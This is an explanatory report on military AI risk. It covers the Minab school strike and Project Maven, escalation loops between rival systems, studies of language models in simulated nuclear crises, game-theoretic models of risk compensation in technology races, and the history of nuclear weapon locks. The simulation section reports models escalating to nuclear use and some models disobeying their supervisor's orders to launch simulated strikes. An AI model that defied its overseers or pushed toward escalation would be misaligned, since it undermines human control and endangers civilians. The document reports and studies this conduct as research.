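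Accounts differ on AI's part in the Iranian school strike. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old data. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays this in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes further than Bloomberg and names only AI as a cause. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. GZERO Media had warned earlier in the year that people were blaming AI for the strike without evidence that the military had used it there.

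These accounts may be compatible. Software can accurately pass on an outdated record, and officers can then approve it because they assume somebody has checked it. If that happened here, the ranking software worked as designed, and a better ranking would not have saved the school. Displaying the record's age might have, if anyone had time to act on it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams must have been working at once.

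A 2019 strike in Syria is a clearer case of harm that followed a correct output. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and caused a third to lose his right arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show whether its occupants were a threat.

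### When two sides' systems meet

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15 minutes. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, rule out a false alarm and reach a leader who can decide. AI could help by analysing the warning faster. But this gives leaders more time to think only if the other side doesn't use similar software to attack sooner.

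A different danger comes from the interaction of systems that each behave sensibly alone. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, probably because that seller didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy to resell. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27. Starting from $100, about 52 rounds would take the price past $23 million, roughly its peak.

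Neither seller's software malfunctioned, and neither seller would have found the problem by testing their own program. Two armies could create a similar loop if each side's software recommended an alert level slightly above the one it observed across the border, as a margin of safety. Each increase would then prompt another. People could interrupt the loop, but only if they recognised that the other side was reacting to their moves and not preparing to attack.

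A financial exchange can pause automated trading for all its traders at once, but no authority can do the same to two rival armies. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent within the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same moment because both traded under its rules.

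Engineers can't learn how two opposing military systems will interact by testing their own side's system more. Armies keep their software secret because an enemy who could run it would look for its weaknesses. Each side therefore has to guess how the other's system works in order to simulate it, and an update can make a good guess out of date. A low failure rate in national trials is weak evidence about how the two systems will behave together, since none of the trials included both. Getting the missing evidence would require some cooperation between the two sides.

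Better tracking of nuclear launchers also adds to the structural risk that a state will fire early for fear of losing them. Suppose a state keeps 100 mobile launchers so that some would survive a surprise attack, and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that none does is about 1 in 38,000. If better tracking raises the rival's chance to 99 per cent, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is 37 per cent.

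No state is known to have tracking this good, and defenders can use decoys, jamming and AI of their own. But a state may also react to tracking that it only fears an adversary has. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND argued in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is useful, but it doesn't cover conventional software that finds the other side's launchers.

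### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces also use language models to prepare assessments and options, so researchers have tested how such models act in simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of eight fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear actions, though rarely, according to the summary by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

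Those models are now obsolete, but Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models in 2025 and found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model made a concession, even when losing. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent backed down only about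 a quarter of the time.

Payne's simulation also included accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told, so the accident looked like deliberate escalation to its opponent. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but this was a deliberate choice in only one case. In the other two, an accident replaced GPT-5.2's choice of a less extreme nuclear option.

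GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This fits the worry about shorter decision times, although Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. The prompts also encouraged boldness, for instance with a warning to one leader that the opportunity might not come again.

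*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a much simpler test, in which nine models chose the final move in a game against a country that could not retaliate. The instructions stressed winning and did not mention civilians, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Five models launched in most or all of their runs in every language tested. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

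The largest study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

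GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so it shows how much the results depend on the set-up:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move, no retaliation possible, told to win (in English) | 100% of runs |
| Payne | Long crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

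The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. Nobody could use them to predict what a model would advise in a real crisis, either. None of the three studies gave people the same choices as the models. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues did, using a simulated conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

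The advice was unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Because the model had to give a short rationale each time, an officer who asked once would see a recommendation with a reason attached, and no sign that the next attempt might produce the opposite.

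Engineers can measure how much a model's answers about escalation vary and can probably reduce that variation, but a consistent model may still favor escalation. In one study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use more often than any other model. A model that advises one government well could still contribute to an escalatory spiral with the model advising its rival, and a test involving only one country would not reveal that risk.

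### The case that better information saves lives

Better information can also calm a crisis. Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs then showed that it had only a handful, which removed a reason for panic. Software that searches images quickly could reduce alarm today by showing that a rival's launchers have not left their bases.

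Supporters make a similar argument about civilians. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes the claim that AI will make operations more accurate and help armies comply with the law. Minab offers some support for this claim, because software that compared old and new satellite images could have flagged the school's new walls and separate entrance. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* argues that nobody should rule out such benefits until there is data. That is fair, but nobody should assume them without data either. One of the few public comparisons, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy in 2024 at about 60 per cent and human analysts' at 84 per cent, though newer versions may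 do much better.

The most relevant figures so far come from Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the toll would have risen to about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

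This is what one would expect if the restraint argument is correct, but it is weak evidence that AI was the cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven. The figures do make it harder to claim confidently that early AI targeting made the campaign safer for civilians.

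A better comparison would need records of every strike, including whether software proposed the target, how old the intelligence was, which rules applied and whom it killed. Armies often introduce software to some units before others, so researchers could compare two similar units that operated under the same rules when only one had the software. They would have to compare total strikes and deaths as well as deaths per strike, and include some measure of what each unit achieved.

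Governments can publish at least part of this. In a report required by Congress, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In Somalia, however, US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm last year, though it acknowledges at least 104 strikes there in 2026 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026).

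Real crises are too rare to compare how people decide with and without AI advice. The nearest substitute would be war games in which experienced officers and officials play the same crisis both ways, against opponents who sometimes have AI advice too. Researchers could then see whether faster information leads people to wait for confirmation or to act sooner, and whether this changes when both sides have AI advice.

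## How rivals respond to safer technology

An army that trusts a weapon more may use it sooner or choose a more powerful version, and its rivals must then decide how to respond. If these reactions are strong enough, research that makes a weapon safer can make a disaster more likely. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of when this happens. The models are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting what a particular government will do, because most of the evidence on such reactions comes from outside military affairs.

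### A safer weapon and a higher risk

Suppose a state can deploy one of two AI systems. The cautious system brings a military gain worth 5 and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which the state loses 50. The powerful system brings a gain of 10 but has a 20 per cent chance of causing the same disaster. Subtracting the expected loss leaves the cautious system worth 4 and the powerful one worth nothing, so the state deploys the cautious system.

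Engineers then cut the powerful system's risk of disaster to 8 per cent. Its expected loss from disaster falls from 10 to 4, so its net value rises to 6. The state switches to this system, so its risk of disaster rises from 2 to 8 per cent.

The state is better off by its own reckoning, so it has made no mistake. But for a neighbour that gains nothing from the weapon and would also lose 50 in a disaster, the expected loss rises from 1 to 4.

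Now suppose the state faces a bitter rival, which doubles the value of both gains because falling behind would be so costly. The powerful system is then already in use before the research begins, and the same research makes everyone safer:

| | Moderate rivalry | Bitter rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of the cautious system | 4 | 9 |
| Net value of the powerful system before the research | 0 | 10 |
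| Net value of the powerful system after the research | 6 | 16 |
| Change in the risk of disaster | 2% to 8% | 20% to 8% |

Under moderate rivalry, the state switches to the powerful system once that system's risk drops below 12 per cent. The risk of disaster then jumps from 2 to almost 12 per cent, and further research brings it down again. Everyone is safer than at the start only once it falls below 2 per cent. Research that stopped at exactly 2 per cent would leave the risk unchanged. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* illustrates a similar outcome, in which everyone learns of a safety breakthrough but the AI systems that companies deploy some years later are just as risky as before.

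### The model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe

The example simplifies a model from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from November 2022 that no journal appears to have published.

In the model, two states compete to be the first to make a new military technology work. Each has a level of knowledge from one to three, and after every round each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. In each round, the states see each other's level and then choose at the same time whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. A state can deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker one. A weaker version is less likely to win but less likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it better. A state at level three has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

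The harm to each state is 1 if there is a disaster and 0 if it wins. The harm from losing is somewhere in between, and Stafford and colleagues call it enmity. Even the most bitter rivals in the model would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In the paper's main numerical example, a state at level two that gets to act with the weaker version has a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens. If the powerful version has a 20 per cent risk of disaster, its chance of winning is 75 per cent. The state that deploys the more powerful version also acts first, so it may win before its rival can act.

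Making the powerful version of a technology safer results in fewer disasters if both states stick to their plans. But it may also lead them to use that version when they would otherwise have used the weaker one or waited. This effect, called risk compensation, appears suddenly in the model, at the point where a state's preference changes.

The figures below come from solving the model with the paper's settings for two states that are both at level two. The overall risk is the chance that either state causes a disaster before the contest ends.

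| | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states adopt the powerful version when its risk falls below | 21% | 34% |
| Overall risk just before they adopt it | 9% | 9% |
| Overall risk just after they adopt it | 22% | 35% |

These figures assume that the states settle on the safest pair of strategies in which neither would gain by changing its own strategy alone. Real rivals might fail to coordinate even on that pair. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, when even the highest level of knowledge was unsafe, and when more than two states competed.

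### Why research helps bitter rivals more reliably

Suppose engineers cut the powerful version's risk from 30 to 15 per cent. The milder rivals then switch to it from the weaker version, and the overall risk between them rises from 9 to 16 per cent. This risk compensation can't happen between the bitter rivals, who already use the most powerful version they have, so the overall risk between them falls from 32 to 16 per cent.

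For the same reason, once both states use the powerful version at every stage of the race, every further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. But a research programme that starts before that point has to reduce the powerful version's risk by much more to leave the world safer than it was. For the milder rivals, it would have to cut that risk to about 8 per cent just to bring the overall risk back to 9 per cent.

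Safety research is more likely to help bitter rivals because, as the table shows, they accept a much more dangerous version of the technology, which leaves more danger to remove. This is not an argument for rivalry, since greater enmity never lowers the overall risk in the model.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made a powerful weapon substantially safer. This advice is difficult to follow because researchers can't observe how much risk a government would accept when deploying a weapon, and that government may be funding their research.

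They also suggest a more practical approach, which is to improve the less powerful version so that states have a reason to prefer it. In the invented example, if engineers also raised the less powerful system's gain from 5 to 8 without adding risk, its net value would be 7. The state would then keep using it even after the research had raised the powerful system's net value to 6.

### What rivals know about each other

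A state's willingness to take risks also depends on how far ahead it believes its rival to be. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this with a different model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a peer-reviewed article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Each state starts with some capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. What remains is its performance, which determines its chance of winning. Only the winner deploys the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely a disaster is.

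Learning a rival's capability can lower or raise the risk. If two states discover that they are far apart in capability, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard has little to gain from reducing safety. If they discover that they are close, both may cut safety drastically.

The balance between these effects depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In the extreme case, the slightest lead guarantees victory. With enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader whose capability is 0.9 ahead of its rival's can then deploy with no risk of disaster. A leader only 0.3 ahead cuts its safety to a third of the maximum, which leaves a 67 per cent chance of disaster.

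Openness is safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In the paper's main example, open knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy only once decisiveness reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning. This suggests that governments should share more about their capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and be more careful near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race to build AI with general human abilities. Verification may ease tensions early in the race, but a laggard that learns its rival has nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system. This second paper proposes sharing the prize so that losing is less frightening.

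Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme and American officials believed the United States was far behind, so it built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet openness might have prevented the race. But the United States built most of its missiles after learning of its lead in 1961, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The model doesn't readily explain this later build-up. The paper's cases, which also include the space race after Sputnik, illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose one case for each combination of conditions.

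The two models seem to disagree about close races. Stafford and colleagues find that a capable state trailing a bitter rival may become more cautious when it catches up, while Emery-Xu and colleagues find that evenly matched states can be the most reckless. The results differ because a state that catches up in the Stafford model can achieve the same performance more safely and may soon master the technology altogether. A state in the Emery-Xu model has no safer stage to wait for, so it can improve its chances only by giving up safety. For a real weapon, it therefore matters whether a few more months of research would make the weapon much safer or only slightly more powerful.

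A safety warning can reveal a state's progress, because only someone working on a technology is likely to discover certain dangers in it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this for competing laboratories. In its model, voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of accidents, even though they prompt some rivals to speed up. Rewarding laboratories for public warnings produces more warnings but also makes rivals more likely to speed up in response to each one. Offering the same reward for confidential warnings reduces that response, because the most advanced laboratories can report a hazard without revealing their lead.

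### Evidence from roads, racetracks and a laboratory

The best-known evidence for risk compensation concerns cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied safety equipment, such as seat belts and padded dashboards, that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without it. Peltzman found that drivers' behaviour had cancelled out almost all of this benefit. Fewer people in cars died, but more pedestrians did.

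Other researchers disputed Peltzman's conclusion. Leon Robertson criticised his statistical methods and later compared cars built before and after the standards took effect. He found fewer deaths among occupants of the newer cars and no offsetting increase among pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had introduced seat belt laws at different dates, and found that greater belt use saved lives without any significant sign that it made drivers more dangerous to others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from earlier technological disasters to AI, states that seat belts "can just as well lead to riskier behavior". For ordinary driving, however, the evidence since Peltzman's study suggests that any such response is too small to cancel the benefit.

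*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the evidence of a large risk-compensation effect in stock-car racing as especially strong, citing two studies of NASCAR drivers. The essay's explanation is that people compensate more when they have more to gain from taking risks. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, but an airline that flew recklessly would save its passengers only a few minutes.

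Aircraft also show how the effect can change over time. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of crashes by making flying attractive. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight. Stafford and colleagues find the same rise and fall in their model.

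Making military AI safer probably encourages more risk-taking in some cases but not others. The software that stops F-16s from hitting the ground gives pilots little reason to take more risks, because they gain little from almost crashing. A more reliable drone for hunting tanks can make new missions possible and give an army an advantage over its enemy, so the army has more reason to use it aggressively. Critics have feared that locks on nuclear weapons might similarly make riskier postures seem acceptable. These are inferences from other fields, and nobody has measured how much armies offset safer AI by taking more risks.

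*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

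The researchers expected players to be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Opponents' behaviour mattered more: by one estimate, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result depended on the statistical model. They looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested again.

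If governments behaved like these players, risk compensation might be weaker than the models imply. People who hardly react when the risk rises from 60 to 90 per cent may not react much when engineers reduce it either. Rivals would still copy each other's recklessness, and better engineering would do little to stop that. However, governments have advisers and more time to think than volunteers in a game, and a military disaster would harm many people besides those who took the risk.

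### What an agreement would change

In the Stafford model, states sometimes take risks that leave both worse off. If the powerful version's risk is 18 per cent, the two evenly matched states with an enmity of 0.3 each expect a loss of 0.22 when both use the weaker version and 0.31 when both use the powerful one, on a scale where a disaster is a loss of 1. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but a state that alone switches to the powerful version can cut its own expected loss to 0.19. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the states would do better if they could commit to more caution. An agreement could provide that commitment if a state would lose enough by breaking it.

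In the invented case, after the research, the powerful system is worth 6 and the cautious one 4 under moderate rivalry, so a state would keep to an agreement against the powerful system only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 2. Under bitter rivalry, the necessary penalty rises from 1 before the research to 7 afterwards. Safety research can therefore make a ban harder to sustain by making the banned weapon more attractive. But an agreement that both sides trusted might reduce their fear of falling behind. If that brought the gains from the powerful system back down to their level under moderate rivalry, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough.

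An agreement could also ban the powerful system until its risk fell below 2 per cent. Safety research could then no longer raise the risk of disaster by encouraging early deployment, and both states would have a reason to fund the research. They would need to agree on a test. Under the rule for failure-free trials, they would need about 150 trials to show that the risk is below 2 per cent, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

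Safety research can also make restraint easier without a formal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Each firm can race ahead or keep pace with safety research.

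Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, as in the paper's examples, and that the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, both firms will limit their development to that speed only if getting ahead of safety would bring a disaster risk of at least 39 per cent a year. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of the top speed, a risk of about 10 per cent a year is enough, because a firm gives up less progress by waiting for it.

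This result is compatible with Stafford and colleagues' because safety research does something different in each model. It makes the most dangerous option less dangerous in Stafford and colleagues' model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it extends what a firm can do with no risk at all. Governments that want safety research to support an agreement should therefore favour work that makes the permitted systems more useful. An army might accept a limit on fully autonomous drones more readily if drones that wait for an operator's approval worked well under jamming.

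Restraint also depends on how soon each side would notice cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress can make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines rivals who would each stop if the other did. If they only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each has more reason to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection solves this problem, because a state that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

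Sharing technology can help hold an agreement together, as can penalties and detection. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because the laggard would lose access to those discoveries if it raced.

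## Nuclear weapon locks and the sharing of safety technology

Nuclear weapon safety is the strongest precedent for reducing a military danger by engineering alone. From the 1960s, the United States put locks, sensors and safer explosives into its warheads because it feared accidents and theft, though no treaty required it to. It also let the Soviet Union know how the locks worked, and some researchers hope that rivals could share AI safety methods in the same way. However, serious nuclear accidents had almost stopped before the best devices arrived, and no device could stop a leader from launching on a false alarm.

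### Three devices for three kinds of failure

In December 1960, American congressmen and scientists toured NATO bases in Europe. One of them, the physicist Harold Agnew, later described allied fighter aircraft on a runway, loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. The sentry could have done little to stop the pilots if they had decided to take off. Agnew took the problem to engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

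The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The designers buried the switch in the warhead so that anyone who tried to cut around it would probably wreck the weapon. The lock protects against unauthorized use by thieves, disloyal officers and allies.

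An environmental sensing device guards against accidental arming by keeping a circuit open until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery. In a missile warhead, for example, the circuit might close only after many seconds of hard acceleration. A warhead that falls off a crane doesn't undergo that acceleration, so it stays safe even if other parts fail.

Insensitive explosives limit the damage from a crash or fire. Every nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive, which squeezes the nuclear core to set it off. If a crash detonates this explosive at one point, a well-designed weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion, but the blast can scatter plutonium over the surrounding land. The explosive TATB is so hard to set off that it normally survives an impact or fire without detonating. *NAVY formalizes a program to reduce the sensitivity of naval ordnance*, a first-hand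 account, describes a February 1977 conference where the Los Alamos weapons laboratory presented its plan to replace the more sensitive explosive HMX with TATB.

In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One fell much as it would have in an attack, opening its parachute and going through most of its arming steps. The accident exposed a gap in the early safeguards, because sensors that detect the conditions of delivery offer little protection when an accident reproduces those conditions. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a stray electrical current might have closed the switch.

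Sandia's answer, which entered service in 1977, combined "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link closes only when it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon also cannot detonate without its weak links, which fail early in a fire, so the heat disables the weapon before it can damage the strong links.

In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be below one in a million for each weapon. The American directive on autonomous weapons has no numerical threshold of this kind. Testers could never have shown by trials alone that a weapon met the 1968 requirement, since they would have needed about three million crashes without a nuclear explosion. They relied instead on a few simple parts whose behaviour in heat or under impact they could predict and test separately. Nobody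 can yet break down a neural network's judgement of a photograph into parts that can be tested this way.

### What the accident record shows

The Pentagon's public list contains 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon has not added any to the list since.

| Period | Accidents | Main safety changes |
|---|---|---|
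| 1950–59 | 19 | Crews often kept the nuclear core apart from the bomb |
| 1960–68 | 12 | Code locks in Europe from 1962 |
| 1969–80 | 1 | Strong and weak links from 1977, TATB from about 1979 |

Thirty-one of the 32 accidents had happened by the end of 1968, about nine years before strong links and TATB began to enter the arsenal, so those technologies can't explain the fall in accidents. A better explanation is that the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers around the clock in January 1968, after a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland. Bombers on such patrols had also been involved in the accidents at Goldsboro and at Palomares in Spain. Ending the patrols was a change in how the Air Force operated the weapons, not a technical fix or an arms control agreement.

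The absence of a nuclear explosion in the 32 accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If all the accidents had carried the same risk, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that each had less than about a 9 per cent chance of causing a nuclear explosion. In many of the early accidents, the core was not in the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible and its absence is not evidence of safety.

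The evidence for insensitive explosives comes from physical tests and from accidents involving bombs that lacked them. At Palomares in 1966, the ordinary explosive in two of the four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over farmland. At Thule it detonated in all four. TATB, an insensitive explosive, would very probably have prevented most of this contamination, and engineers can test how it behaves by burning it, dropping it and shooting at it. The effect of the locks is harder to demonstrate. There is no publicly known case of somebody trying to set off an American weapon and failing because they lacked the code, though the locks may have discouraged people from trying.

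Even the United States, which invented these devices, was slow to adopt them. A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress in 1990 that only about half of the American arsenal had the modern strong-link system and about a quarter had insensitive explosives. TATB, the insensitive explosive, releases less energy than the more sensitive HMX, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier. The Navy chose HMX for the warheads on its Trident II missiles, partly to preserve the missiles' range and the number of warheads each could carry.

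Commanders also worried that a lock might fail in a war or that the code might not arrive. American missile submarines had no comparable coded control until about 1997. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, it armed them with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. An army that expects jamming has the same reason to resist a lock on its drones, because the code might not get through.

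### What the devices left untouched

The locks didn't limit how many weapons a state built. The world had about 29,000 nuclear warheads in 1962, when Kennedy ordered the locks, and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000 because of treaties, unilateral cuts and the end of the Cold War.

Hundreds of missiles also remained ready to launch within minutes. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training scenario into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. Officers recognised both alarms as false before anybody launched. A permissive action link can't stop a leader who believes a false warning or decides to start a nuclear war, because the leader can supply the right code.

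As with nuclear weapons, a technical device can prevent only some of the dangers of military AI. A code could stop a thief from using a stolen drone, but it would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because American commanders had authorised it.

### Ding's four cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States helped other nuclear powers to protect their weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), he compares four cases and argues that the outcomes depended on the complexity of the technology and the relationships between technical experts, as well as on politics.

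| Country and period | What the United States did | Technology and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Made the idea of the locks known | A simple device that Soviet engineers could build themselves |
| China, 1990–99 | Did not share lock technology | A complex system, with limited trust between the weapons laboratories |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Helped with physical security but not locks | A complex system, with little contact between experts |
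| Russia, 1994–2007 | Held long exchanges on warhead safety and security | A complex field, with laboratories that had learned to work together |

The early locks were simple enough that American officials could share the idea without handing over blueprints or seeing inside Soviet bombs. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the approach at a public conference in December 1962, and the Soviet Union could work out the details itself. The Soviet Union later installed its own locks, but how much the American disclosure contributed is uncertain, since Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep tight control over their officers.

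By the 1990s, designers were building the locks into the electronics of each warhead. To help another country install a lock, American engineers would have had to discuss how that country's weapon worked and reveal something about their own. Much of the necessary skill was also hard to write down. That kind of help requires engineers to meet repeatedly, learn what they may discuss and trust each other not to use the meetings for spying. American and Russian laboratories built this trust over years of joint work. They agreed on security rules beforehand and generally discussed methods and procedures instead of particular weapon designs.

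The United States paid for training and equipment, such as night-vision goggles, for Pakistan, but it withheld nuclear weapon locks. American lawyers worried about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let the United States disable the weapon. A state would have at least as much reason to distrust AI software from a rival, which is an argument for sharing designs that the recipient can build and inspect itself.

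American and Chinese weapons scientists had known each other for more than a decade by 1990, so a lack of contact doesn't fully explain the Chinese case. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, traces the relationship in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). A Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978. Six months later, Agnew had dinner in Washington with the physicist K.C. Wang, without knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Knowing a few senior people evidently wasn't enough to make the transfer of a sensitive device acceptable.

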